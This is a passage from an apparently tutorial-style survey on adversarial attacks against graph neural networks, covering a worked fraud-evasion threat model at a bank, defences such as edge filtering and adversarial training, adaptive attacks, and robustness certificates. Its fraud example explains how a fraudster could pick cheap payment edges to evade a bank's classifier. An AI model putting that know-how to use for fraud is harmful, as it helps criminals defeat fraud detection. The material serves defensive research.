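Estimating a gang's resources is harder. Choi and colleagues made the budget proportional to the total degree of the gang's nodes, reasoning that a larger, better-connected gang has more resources. But a fraudulent account may have many edges because many victims have sent it money, and its owner may not be able to create many more. A bank could instead base its estimate on how much money a fraudster stands to gain.

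### An illustration: three accounts at a bank

The following threat model is an illustration with invented figures. A fraudster outside the bank controls three fraudulent accounts and wants the bank's GCN to label them honest.

| Part of the threat model | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Edges the fraudster can add | Payments from the three accounts to 30 shops and 30 private sellers, which makes 180 possible edges |
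| Edges the fraudster can delete | None, because the bank uses its full payment history |
| Cost of a new edge | €5 for a shop, €15 for a private seller |
| Local limit | €40 and five new recipients per account |
| Global limit | €100 in total, and therefore at most 15 new edges |
| True label | Fraudulent before and after the attack |

The €40 is what the fraudster expects to earn by keeping one account open for another month. The limit of five comes from the bank, which manually reviews any account that pays more than five new recipients in a month. The €100 is all the money the fraudster has. Fifteen payments to shops would cost only €75, but the fraudster could afford at most six to private sellers.

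If the bank deleted payments from its graph after 90 days, the fraudster could also remove an edge by exchanging no payments with an accomplice for 90 days. The cost would then be the income lost during that time.

The bank should search for the worst attack within these limits using its own copy of the model, even if the fraudster could find that attack only by luck or trial and error.

Suppose three accounts are accomplices, each with the same evidence as the fraudulent account in the earlier examples, where the sum starts at 0.736. A shop and a private seller look equally honest, with s = −1.5 for both, but the shop has 2,000 earlier links, so a payment to it adds only about −0.03. Five such payments cost €25 and leave the sum at about 0.46, so the account still looks fraudulent. One payment to a private seller with a single earlier link costs €15 and lowers the sum to −0.169. The fraudster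 can therefore disguise all three accounts for €45 by paying a different seller from each, but the attack would fail if all three paid the same seller.

A test that counted only edge flips would treat an edge to a shop and an edge to a private seller as equally hard to add. If the test allowed only payments to shops, the accounts would wrongly appear safe from five new edges.

For a real system, the bank could report the share of fraudulent accounts it misses at each level of attacker spending, at a fixed rate of false alarms on honest accounts. It should report the same figure for a model that uses only the accounts' features. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* describes a "trust trap", in which the graph improves predictions on clean data but gives no advantage, or does harm, under the worst attack the budget allows. In this example, a model that used only the three accounts' own features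 would still catch them all.

The bank should also check how much the result depends on its guesses about cost. If a payment to a suitable private seller cost more than €33.33, the fraudster could no longer afford to disguise all three accounts. Above €40, disguising even one would not be worth the money.

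## Which defences work against a few well-chosen edges?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked graphs, has the best experimental support, provided the model can also learn how much to rely on a node's neighbours. Defences that remove or down-weight suspicious edges often work well against attacks designed for an ordinary GCN, but most lose much of their advantage against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Operators can also delay new edges or review vulnerable accounts, but there is little direct evidence that these measures work.

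### Removing suspicious edges

Attackers tend to link dissimilar nodes, so the simplest defence removes edges between nodes with little in common. Jaccard-GCN, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two nodes joined by each edge, deletes edges below a threshold and runs an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

Suppose the threshold is 0.03 and two linked papers contain 20 words each. If they share one word, their similarity is 1/39, or 0.026, and the defence deletes the edge. If they share two, the similarity is 2/38, or 0.053, and the edge stays. An attacker who knows the threshold can therefore look for papers from another class that share at least two words with the target.

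SVD-GCN targets edges that don't fit the overall structure of the graph, and doesn't use the node features to do so. It breaks the adjacency matrix into a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the few that explain most of the matrix, which gives a low-rank reconstruction. Dense groups of nodes produce strong patterns, while a stray edge between two groups mostly belongs to the weak ones that SVD-GCN discards.

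For example, suppose there are two groups of ten accounts, and every account is linked to itself and to all others in its group. An attacker adds one link between the groups. If the defence keeps the two strongest patterns, the false link has a weight of only about 0.19 in the reconstructed matrix, while the genuine links keep weights close to one. Real graphs are less tidy, so the reconstruction also weakens some genuine links.

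A more recent method removes edges that fit badly with what a trained model has learned. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, describes four steps:

1. Train a GNN and record each node's values in the hidden layer.
2. Build a second graph by linking each node to the nodes with the most similar values.
3. Score every edge in the original graph. The score is high if the edge joins nodes that are far apart in the second graph.
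4. Delete the edges with the highest scores.

To calculate the scores, the method looks for ways of assigning a number x to every node that make this ratio large:

Σ (x_p − x_q)² over the original edges / Σ (x_p − x_q)² over the edges of the second graph

The ratio is large when the numbers differ a lot between nodes linked in the original graph, but little between nodes with similar hidden values. For each of the best few assignments, the method squares the difference between the numbers at an edge's two ends and multiplies the result by that assignment's ratio. The edge's score is the sum of these products.

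Wang deleted 20% of the edges in Citeseer, then added malicious edges and measured a GCN's accuracy:

| Edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| About 15% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

Accuracy on the pruned graph hardly changed under attack, but pruning itself lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, as much as the largest attack did for the unpruned model. With 5% or 10% of edges added, the unpruned model was still more accurate than the pruned one.

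The test also doesn't show that the method can find malicious edges, because Wang added them after the pruning. The attack, which linked each target to a similar node from another class, was weak too, and at 5% of edges it lowered accuracy by less than one point. Metattack's poisoning lowered a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer by about six points with the same share of edges.

### Giving some neighbours less weight

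GNNGuard adjusts the weight of each neighbour in every layer, rather than simply keeping or deleting each edge. It compares the target's current list of numbers with the neighbour's using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Similar neighbours get more weight, and very dissimilar ones get none. It also smooths the weights from one layer to the next.

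The fraudulent account from the earlier example and its two accomplices each have s = 0.5, and an honest-looking new neighbour has s = −1.5. The plain average of the four is zero. If the weights instead equal the similarities, which are 1 for the account itself, 0.9 for each accomplice and 0.1 for the new neighbour, the weighted total is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.15 = 1.25, so the model still labels the account fraudulent.

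The attacker can respond by choosing less conspicuous neighbours. Three accounts with a similarity of 0.6 and s = −0.8 would together contribute −1.44, just enough to outweigh the original 1.40. In this example, the defence raises the number of payments the attacker needs from one to three but doesn't stop the attack.

The soft median, which Geisler and colleagues introduced alongside PR-BCD, limits the influence of extreme values. It finds the median of the values of the target node and its neighbours, gives each node a weight that falls with its distance from the median, and takes the weighted average. An exact median has a higher breakdown point than an average, but it is harder to train with than the soft median.

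If the weights are e^(−distance), the new neighbour at −1.5 is 2 away from the median of 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.14, compared with 1 for the others. The weighted average is 0.41. A more extreme neighbour at −4.2 gets a weight of 0.009 and the average is 0.49, whereas in an ordinary GCN it would do more damage than the neighbour at −1.5.

To defeat the soft median, the attacker has to move the median itself. Adding three neighbours at −1.5, which then make up half of the six values, lowers both the median and the weighted average to −0.5. Deleting both accomplices and adding one such neighbour also takes three flips and has the same effect. Deletions can therefore be as useful as additions against this defence, although they are much weaker against a GCN.

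### What survives an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested how much of the robustness reported for such defences was real. They surveyed 49 published defences and, before running any experiments, chose seven that covered the main approaches. Four were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and a version of the soft median. The other three were:

- ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph together with the model's weights. Its training favours graphs that are sparse and low-rank and in which linked nodes have similar features.
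- RGCN, which represents each node by a mean and a variance and gives uncertain features less weight.
- GRAND, which randomly removes features during training and rewards the model for making consistent predictions.

Earlier tests had usually chosen edge flips to mislead an ordinary GCN and then applied them to the defended model. Some of these flips are wasted because the defence removes or discounts the edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and its defence. For single targets, they tried every possible flip at the target or its neighbours, made the most damaging one and repeated. This greedy method works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs.

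Gradient-based attacks took more work. A hard filter gives no gradient for the edges it removes, so the researchers switched these filters off during the search and restored them for the final test. They also replaced cross-entropy with better losses, such as the tanh margin, and tuned the attack's settings for each defence.

In SVD-GCN, gradients through the reconstruction were unstable. The researchers replaced it with an approximation:

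reconstruction(A + δA) ≈ reconstruction(A) + δA ∘ weights(A)

Here δA holds the attacker's changes, and ∘ means multiplying matching entries. The weights estimate how much of each change would remain after the reconstruction, so the search could avoid edges that the defence would filter out. Changing 2% of the edges on Cora-ML reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. Links to well-connected nodes were especially effective, probably because such nodes feature heavily in the patterns that the defence keeps.

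Edge flips found against one trained copy of ProGNN often failed when the researchers retrained it from a different random start, but searching against several copies at once produced flips that worked more generally. Breaking Jaccard-GCN for the first time took about half an hour of work, while SVD-GCN took three days.

Measured robustness was on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. For attacks on the whole graph, robustness is the area between the model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph, so a 40% drop doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points. Suppose a defended GNN starts 20 points ahead of the graph-free model and loses this lead steadily. If the lead disappears when the attacker has changed 10% of the edges, the area is 100. If an adaptive attack removes the lead at 6%, the area is 60,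 a drop of 40%.

Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN against global attacks, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the soft median kept some of their advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported. The results also depended on the graph, with GRAND doing better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. Against attacks on single targets, most defences helped little or not at all. The researchers tuned each defence to be as robust as they could make it without lowering its ordinary accuracy, so the comparisons were fair to the defences.

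The best attacks also differed between defences. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median. A defence that looks robust to added edges may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks.

Researchers can use the attacked graphs from this study to quickly check a new defence. If one of them misleads the model, the defence isn't robust to that attack. But passing the check is weak evidence of robustness, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had lacked the graphs made specifically to attack it.

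Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when they attacked single nodes with MiBTack. A GCN protected by a Jaccard filter with a threshold of 0.03 still classified about 70% of the Cora targets correctly when the flips had been chosen for an ordinary GCN. When they restricted MiBTack to edges that would pass the filter, accuracy on the targets fell close to zero, and the attack needed only slightly more flips. RGCN also failed when MiBTack attacked it directly.

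*GPromptShield* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures. Many defences rely on one property that separates malicious edges from genuine ones, and an attacker can choose edges that look normal on that property. The paper describes a detector that learns from edges generated by attacks instead of relying on a hand-picked property. An attacker who knows the detector might still find edges unlike those it learned from, so this method needs an adaptive test too.

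A real fraudster may not know the model as well as the attackers in these tests. A filter could then stop some attacks, as it did for most targets in the transferred MiBTack test. But even without the model's weights, an attacker could guess that a bank distrusts links between very different accounts, and avoid them. Filtering may be a useful extra obstacle, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

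### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model's weights instead of cleaning the graph. In each round, it attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights to fit the correct labels on the attacked graph. The aim is

minimise over W the maximum over A′ of Σ loss(v; A′, W)

The sum runs over the labelled nodes v, and A′ can be any graph within the attacker's budget. The attack only approximates the maximum, so training against a weak attack can produce a model that is robust only to weak attacks.

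*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, by Gosch, Geisler and others, identified a flaw in earlier tests of this defence. Those tests were transductive, so the training graph already contained the test nodes and their original edges. A defender could store that graph and use it in place of any attacked graph. The model would lose no accuracy under attack, but it would also ignore every genuine change to the graph, so it would be useless for scoring new payments.

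Earlier models didn't store the graph, but the self-training they used could give them a similar advantage. In self-training, one model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those predictions. Because these nodes included the test nodes, the second model could memorise their predicted labels before the attack. On Cora, most of the apparent gain from adversarial training came from self-training. Without self-training, adversarial training could even make a GCN less robust.

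The researchers therefore left the test nodes out of the training graph and added them afterwards. They also developed LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that limits edge flips at each node as well as across the whole graph. It ranks possible flips by how promising they are and accepts each one only if the global budget and the local budgets of both nodes allow it. On most graphs, the local budget was half a node's degree, rounded down.

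The defence worked best with GPR-GNN, which learns a separate weight for information from each distance. If H holds each node's scores from its own features, the model computes

softmax(γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + …)

A GCN combines neighbours in a fixed way, but adversarial training can adjust each γ in GPR-GNN so that the model relies less on distances that an attacker can easily exploit. The table shows accuracy on Citeseer. The adversarially trained models were trained on LR-BCD attacks, and every attack in the table was aimed at the specific model being tested.

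| Model | No attack | 10% budget, with local limits | 25% budget, with local limits | 25% budget, no local limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 54.7% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| Soft median | 72.9% | 64.2% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 71.8% | 62.5% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| GPR-GNN | 74.2% | 58.9% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPR-GNN, adversarially trained | 73.7% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 60.9% |

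Combining a flexible model with adversarial training kept almost all of the model's accuracy when the attack had local limits, and still helped considerably without them. Neither was enough on its own. The soft median also did better here than Mujkanovic and colleagues' results might suggest, perhaps because they tried a wider range of attacks on each defence.

The percentages refer to edges at the test nodes, which made up a tenth of the graph. On Cora-ML, a 10% budget is about 80 flips for 281 test nodes, assuming they have average degree. With local limits, these flips caused about 65 new errors in the ordinary GCN, almost one per flip, but only about 18 in the adversarially trained GPR-GNN, or roughly one for every four flips.

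Despite these results, the model may still be vulnerable to some single-edge attacks. The local budget ruled out direct attacks on nodes with only one edge, which are among the most vulnerable. The attacks without local limits included such nodes but spread a shared budget over many targets. EvA, which appeared two years later, was often stronger than PR-BCD against undefended models, so a new attack might lower the figures.

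Training against attacks usually lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly. GPR-GNN lost half a point on Citeseer and about two points on Squirrel, but gained 1.7 points on Pubmed. Training is slower because each round includes an attack, and the defender has to choose a realistic budget in advance. On Citeseer with a 25% budget, GPR-GNN did better against the kind of attack it had trained on. Under attacks with local limits, it classified 70.1% of test nodes correctly after training on such attacks, compared with 68.5% after training on attacks without local limits. Under attacks without local limits, the second model did better, with 64.3% compared with 60.9%. The method covers evasion, so a bank that retrains on recent payments would need a separate test for poisoning.

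### Newer kinds of model

Graph transformers let each node draw on every other node, not just its neighbours. They learn about the graph through extra inputs, such as the number of steps between two nodes. One new edge can shorten many of these distances at once. Step counts are whole numbers with no useful gradient, so an adaptive attack needs a smooth approximation of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) presents attacks of this kind and shows that some of these models are extremely fragile, so replacing a GCN with a graph transformer is not a defence in itself. Training on the attacks made the models more robust.

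Another recent approach keeps the GNN but uses a language model to turn each node's text into features. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight ways of producing such features with three GNNs, giving 24 models. They poisoned the graph before training and compared the models with GNNs that used simpler word-based features.

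The next table shows a GCN's accuracy on the target nodes before and after a Nettack attack that allowed five changes per target, the highest setting in a test that ranged from one to five. The last column uses whichever language-model features gave the best accuracy after the attack. The accuracies before the attack are calculated from the relative drops that Ma and colleagues report.

| Graph | Word-based features | Best language-model features |
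|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85% → 58% | 85% → 68% |
| Pubmed | 89% → 71% | 90% → 85% |
| Products bought together | 85% → 75% | 89% → 86% |
| Computer science papers from 2023 onwards | 68% → 56% | 78% → 67% |

Better features clearly helped on Pubmed, where the accuracy lost to the attack fell from about 19 points to six. On the newest graph, most of their advantage existed before the attack, and they reduced the drop only slightly. Not every language model helped. On Cora, a GCN using one of OpenAI's embedding models lost about 32% of its accuracy, the same share as with word-based features.

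Ma and colleagues included the newest graph because the language models might have seen the older graphs' papers or labels during training. They also trained one language model on varying amounts of test data, which raised accuracy but did not much change the relative drop under attack.

None of the 24 models faced an adaptive attack. The attacker had the graph, its text and some labels, but didn't know which model would train on them. All the targets had more than ten edges, so the results are weak evidence about accounts with one or two. A language model may give the GNN better evidence about each node, but an attacker can still look for edges that mislead the GNN.

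Ma and colleagues also proposed removing edges between nodes whose language-model features were dissimilar. After Metattack had changed 20% of Pubmed's edges, this filter raised one GCN's accuracy from 84.9% to 94.2%, slightly above its accuracy on the clean graph. The filter made almost no difference on Cora. It was not tested against attacks designed to evade it, and neither was Jaccard-GCN at first. An attacker could try to evade the filter by adding edges between nodes that have similar text but belong to different classes.

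### Safeguards in a running system

A bank can also control when an edge affects the model and which decisions people check. The studies discussed here didn't test delays, or weights based on an edge's age or cost, against an attacker. The following examples show why such measures could help, but a bank would have to test them on its own records.

**Delaying new edges.** A bank could score each account twice, with and without all payments from the past 30 days, and act on the higher fraud score. If the model's weights stay fixed, new payments could not lower an account's score below its value on the older graph. In the earlier threat model, payments a fraudster sent today would not protect the next month's €40 of income. New evidence of fraud would still raise the score immediately.

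The delay can harm honest customers, whose genuine payments might take 30 days to clear them of suspicion. Someone could also send money from known fraudulent accounts to an honest customer and immediately raise that customer's fraud score. The delay doesn't help with new accounts, which have no older edges, or with fraudsters who prepare accounts months in advance. If the bank retrains the model, it also has to keep recent payments out of the training graph.

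**Giving new or cheap edges less weight** forces the attacker to add more of them. Suppose a recent payment counts as half an edge in the GCN example with two accomplices. One payment to the honest-looking account with a single earlier link then leaves the sum at 0.240 instead of −0.169, so the fraudster needs two such payments to different accounts. If each payment counts as a tenth of an edge, the fraudster needs seven, which would exceed the earlier threat model's limit of five new recipients and trigger a manual review.

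Weighting payments by age merely delays a patient attacker, because each payment eventually counts in full. Weighting them by size increases the money an attacker needs, but an accomplice could return a large payment later. These rules also discount genuine payments that are recent or small, and the bank won't know how much accuracy this loses until it measures it.

The bank could compare the GNN with a model that uses only account features, and review accounts that only the second model flags as fraudulent. Added edges can't directly change that model's output. But the features must be hard to manipulate. If they include an account's usual payment size, the payments in an edge attack could change them too.

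Reviewing every disagreement could also take a lot of work. If the GNN is right on 83% of nodes and the graph-free model on 60%, they must disagree on at least 23% of them, even without an attack. A bank could limit the work by checking only accounts that the GNN labels honest but the graph-free model scores as very likely fraudulent.

MiBTack's results support paying extra attention to accounts with few edges as well as those with low-confidence predictions. Reviewing accounts that the model clears by a small margin could catch an attack that uses the fewest possible edge flips, but the attacker can avoid this review by adding another edge to increase the margin.

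Checking every account with few edges may take too much work, because such accounts can make up most of a graph. A narrower check would remove a cleared account's recent edges one at a time, rerunning the model each time. If removing an edge changes the prediction to "fraudulent", an investigator looks at that payment. This check always flags an attack that adds a single edge at the target after training, provided the model was right before the attack, because removing that edge restores the original graph.

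An account with eight recent edges needs eight extra predictions. Checking for two-edge attacks adds 28 more, one for each pair of edges. False alarms may be a bigger problem than computing time. In the exhaustive test by Chen and colleagues, deleting one edge changed the GCN's prediction for about 14% of nodes in Cora, where nobody had added malicious edges. The bank would flag fewer accounts if it checked only recent edges and only changes from "honest" to "fraudulent", but it would still miss attacks through other accounts and attacks that use more edges than it checks.

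## When can a prediction be proven stable under a few edge changes?

Researchers can prove that some predictions withstand a few edge flips, but the strongest guarantees apply to models that depend very little on any single edge. An ordinary GCN's predictions often can't be proven stable, because one well-chosen flip would change them.

### Two bounds on the same number

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. The certified radius is the largest number of edge flips that the proof covers. It gives a lower bound on the flips an attacker needs, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. If an attack succeeds with four flips and the certified radius is one, the smallest successful attack uses two, three or four flips.

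Both bounds must apply to the same model and the same permitted flips. In the exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues, one flip changed a GCN's prediction for almost 80% of the nodes in Cora, so at most about a fifth of those predictions could be certified against a single arbitrary flip.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given number of edge flips.

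### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the most common answer. Researchers first used it on images, where they added random noise to the pixels. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, adapted it to edges. For each pair of nodes that the attacker might flip, the noise leaves the pair alone with probability β and flips it with probability 1 − β. The smoothed model is

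g(s) = the class c with the largest Pr(f(s ⊕ ε) = c)

Here s lists which pairs are linked, ε marks the pairs that the noise flips, ⊕ applies those flips, and f is any GNN.

Suppose β is 0.7 and a GNN labels an account "fraudulent" on 90% of the noisy copies and "honest" on 10%. The fraudster then adds one payment. That payment was present in 30% of the copies before the attack and is present in 70% afterwards. In the worst case, every "honest" answer came from a copy with the payment, so the GNN answered "honest" on a third of those copies. After the attack, "honest" therefore gets a third of 70%, or about 23% of all copies, and "fraudulent" keeps the majority with about 77%. The argument works for any GNN because it uses only the vote shares.

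By the same reasoning, with two classes, a label needs more than 78.6% of the votes to be guaranteed stable against one flip, 90% against two and 97.1% against five. Wang and colleagues proved that such bounds are tight, meaning that beyond the certified radius, some model with the same vote shares would tie or change its prediction. A particular GNN may still withstand more flips than its certificate covers.

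There are too many possible copies to test them all, so the vote shares must come from a random sample, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Wang and colleagues used a confidence level of 99.9%. With 50,000 copies per node, their smoothed GCN on Cora had a certified accuracy of 55% for five flips, 50% for ten and 49% for fifteen. For one or two flips it must be at least 55%, because a certificate for five flips also covers fewer. These results assume that the attacker can flip edges only at the target, and only after training.

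These figures look surprisingly good next to an ordinary GCN's results under attack, but they rely on very strong noise. A node in Cora has about four edges and 2,707 possible ones. With β at 0.7, a typical noisy copy keeps three of the node's real neighbours and adds about 800 random ones. At β = 0.5 the copies contain no information about the target's links, so flipping those links cannot affect the vote and the model has to rely on features. Wang and colleagues found that less noise gave better accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the number of flips grew. Ordinary GCNs reach about 80% on Cora, so the 55% for five flips is a considerable drop. Part of the drop is lost accuracy, and part is correct predictions whose certified radius is too small.

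### Noise for sparse graphs

If the attacker can add or remove an edge between any two nodes, the noise has to cover every pair. Flipping 1% of the unconnected pairs in Cora-ML would add about 39,000 edges to the 7,981 real ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the number as 78,961, which counts each pair twice, but by either count the added edges would far outnumber the real ones.

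They therefore used separate probabilities for deleting and adding edges. One test deleted each existing edge with probability 0.4 and added each absent edge with probability 0.00002. On a graph the size of Cora-ML, this deletes about 3,200 edges and adds about 80.

They certified larger changes to the words in a paper's features when they used separate probabilities for adding and deleting words. With the same probability for both, the average certified radius was about two words, whether added or deleted. With separate probabilities, it was 10.0 for deleted words and 3.4 for added ones. Accuracy without an attack differed by at most 2% across the noise levels they tried.

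Predictions were harder to certify against edge changes than against feature changes, and hardest to certify against added edges, which is consistent with the attack results. APPNP was more robust to edge changes than the GCN or GAT, but Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three was really robust.

Certificates against edge deletions improve considerably if the noise only deletes edges. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability p, and the attacker deletes r edges. The noisy copies of the attacked graph then look like the noisy copies of the original graph in which the noise deleted those same r edges. These make up a share pʳ of all noisy copies of the original. The right label therefore keeps its majority if wrong votes make up less than pʳ/2 of all votes on the original graph, even if every wrong vote comes from these copies. The table shows the share of votes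 a label needs.

| Noise | Flips covered | 1 flip | 2 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips every pair with probability 0.3 | Additions and deletions | 78.6% | 90.0% | 97.1% |
| Deletes edges with probability 0.4 | Deletions | 80.0% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| Deletes edges with probability 0.8 | Deletions | 60.0% | 68.0% | 83.6% |

Deleting more edges makes the certificate easier to get, but it also leaves the model with less of the graph.

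A guarantee against deletions can also protect a bank from added edges, as Bojchevski and colleagues point out. The bank sees the graph after the fraudster has added a payment, so deleting that payment would restore the original graph. If the smoothed model labels the account "honest" and the certificate covers one deletion, the model would also have labelled it "honest" without the false payment, so that payment can't be the reason for the label. For one edge, this is the same idea as removing recent payments one at a time and rerunning the model, but the certificate covers every edge in the graph.

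### Voting over divided graphs

Another kind of certificate divides the edges among many subgraphs, each of which supplies one vote, so flipping one edge can affect only one vote. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PGNNCert. It assigns each edge to one of S subgraphs using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the names of the edge's two nodes into a number. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features. PGNNCert trains a separate GNN on each subgraph and takes a majority vote of their predictions.

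The rule looks only at the two nodes, so adding or deleting an edge doesn't move any other edge to a different subgraph. At most one GNN changes. If the leading class has n_a votes and the runner-up has n_b, the certified radius is

P = ⌊(n_a − n_b − tie) / 2⌋

where "tie" is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The division by two is there because a changed GNN can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. A vote of 41 to 19 therefore survives ten edge flips, which could at worst make it 31 to 29. An eleventh could produce a tie.

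PGNNCert covers changes to the training data, and its guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) introduced a companion method that covers changes after training. This method runs one trained GNN on all the subgraphs and counts each answer as a vote.

A single new account can have many edges, and each would count separately in this scheme. Li and colleagues therefore also tested a division by node, which treats every edge as two directed edges and puts all the edges leaving a node into the same subgraph. A new account then affects only one GNN, however many edges it has, but flipping an edge between existing nodes can affect two. The 41–19 vote would survive ten new accounts or five edge flips.

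This difference matters for the fraud gangs that Choi and colleagues simulated, which on average added 25 fake nodes and 2,120 edges to the review graph. With 50 or 60 votes, a nearly unanimous result could certify a prediction against that many added nodes, but no result could certify it against that many added edges.

Dividing the graph cost little accuracy on most of the node-classification datasets:

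| Graph | Ordinary GCN | PGNNCert, divided by edge | PGNNCert, divided by node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 68% | 68% |
| Citeseer | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Pubmed | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| Amazon-C (products) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

On Cora-ML, with 60 subgraphs divided by node, certified accuracy was 58.8% at a radius of 25, which covers 12 edge flips. That is far more than the one or two flips MiBTack usually needed on Cora.

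The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the votes hardly use the target's edges. If the graph is divided by edge into 50 subgraphs, a node with six edges has no neighbours in at least 44 of them, and the GNNs for those subgraphs have to classify it from its own features. The problem gets worse as the guarantee covers more changed edges. Li and Wang report certified node accuracy of about 70% for 200 changed edges, but that requires a lead of at least 400 votes and so at least 400 subgraphs. On a graph the size of Cora-ML, each would contain about 20 edges. The natural comparison is with a model that ignores the graph, because edge flips cannot change its predictions.

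The guarantees were weaker for classifying whole graphs. The table compares certified accuracy across three tests, including one on CIFAR10 images converted into graphs of neighbouring image regions. The ranges and minimums are inferred from the certified accuracy reported for other numbers of flips.

| Method and data | No flips | 1 flip | 2 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed GCN, Cora | – | At least 55% | At least 55% | 55% |
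| PGNNCert by node, Cora-ML | 67.5% | At least 58.8% | At least 58.8% | At least 58.8% |
| PGNNCert by edge, CIFAR10 graphs | 59.6% | 55.6% | 48.2–55.6% | 10.7% |

On a collection of protein graphs, certified accuracy for the edge division fell from 74.4% with no changes to 51.8% with five and 26.0% with ten. Those changes are the total across the whole training set of more than 550 graphs. One altered edge in any of these graphs can change a GNN that votes on every test graph.

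PGNNCert also requires training 50 or 60 models instead of one, although the training can run in parallel. Li and colleagues describe this extra training as the method's main limitation for large GNNs.

### Exact verification

Exact verification checks the GNN an operator already has, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas smoothing and voting protect new models built for the purpose. GNNev, the verifier by Liu and colleagues, describes a successful attack as a set of equations and inequalities, then uses a solver to check whether any attack satisfies them all.

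Each edge that the attacker may flip gets a binary variable, and other variables hold each node's values in every layer of the GNN. Constraints reproduce the model's calculations and limit the flips at each node and in total. A final constraint requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the predicted one. The flips in any solution the solver finds are therefore an attack, and a proof that no solution exists shows that the prediction is safe within the budget. Raising the budget one flip at a time until a solution appears would give the exact minimum number of flips for an attack.

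Proving stability is hard because edge changes can be combined in many ways. GNNev first computes the range that each value in the network can take within the attacker's budget. Suppose a node averages two neighbours with values of 0.5 each, and the attacker may either add one neighbour, with a value of −1.5 or −0.8, or delete one of the existing two. With a budget of one change, the average must lie between −0.17 and 0.5. A cruder bound that ignored the budget would extend down to −1.5. Narrower ranges leave the solver with fewer cases to check.

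GNNev then starts from the last layer and adds earlier layers only if needed. If the ranges already rule out a wrong prediction, it can stop before including thousands of nodes two or three steps away.

Liu and colleagues tested their verifier on three-layer GNNs, using Cora, Citeseer and fraud data from Amazon and Yelp, among others, with one processor core and a limit of 300 seconds per prediction. With a budget of two deletions and a GNN that sums over neighbours, it finished every node within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on Citeseer. That test compared the predicted class with only one other class, to match an older verifier. Tests against all classes were harder, especially for GNNs that take the maximum over neighbours, once the budget reached five deletions. According to Liu and colleagues, a newer verifier called RobLight is faster but handles only edge changes.

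GNNev can also handle added edges, but only from a list chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues sampled several absent edges for each node, and a proof for those doesn't cover the thousands of others. This is a serious gap, since additions are the most effective attacks on a GCN. The method is better suited to an attacker with few options. In the earlier bank example, the fraudster had only 180 possible payments, so the bank could list them all, though the solver might not finish in time.

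The verifier often found an attack instead of a proof, and a small budget was usually enough. GNNs that average over neighbours were the most vulnerable. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, changing one edge could make such a GNN wrongly predict a mutagenic effect for 12.7% of the graphs, though some of the altered molecules were chemically impossible.

### Certifying many nodes together

A certificate for one node assumes that the attacker can use the whole budget of edge changes against that node. This is too pessimistic if the same budget has to cover many targets. A collective certificate gives an upper bound on how many predictions can change at once.

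Suppose a bank has 100 accounts, each with a certified radius of two, and a fraudster can flip nine edges anywhere in the graph. No account is individually guaranteed to keep its prediction under nine flips. But changing any one prediction takes at least three flips, so if each flip can affect at most one account, at most three predictions can change and at least 97 must stay the same, although nobody can know in advance which ones.

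Real neighbourhoods overlap, so one edge flip may count towards attacks on several accounts. Certification then requires finding the largest number of predictions the attacker could change within the budget, or an upper bound on that number. A GNN with few layers limits this overlap, but only if the weights are fixed. In PGNNCert, for example, one altered edge can change a GNN that votes on every node, so the bank couldn't simply divide the fraudster's budget by three.

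### Attacking the guarantees

An attacker can also try to remove certificates without changing any labels. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA, their evolutionary search, against a smoothed and adversarially trained GPR-GNN on Cora-ML. The certificates covered three deletions and no additions, and the noise deleted edges with probability 0.4. With these settings, a label needs about 97% of the votes to be certified. If an attack lowers the label's share from 98% to 95%, the prediction stays the same but the node loses its certificate.

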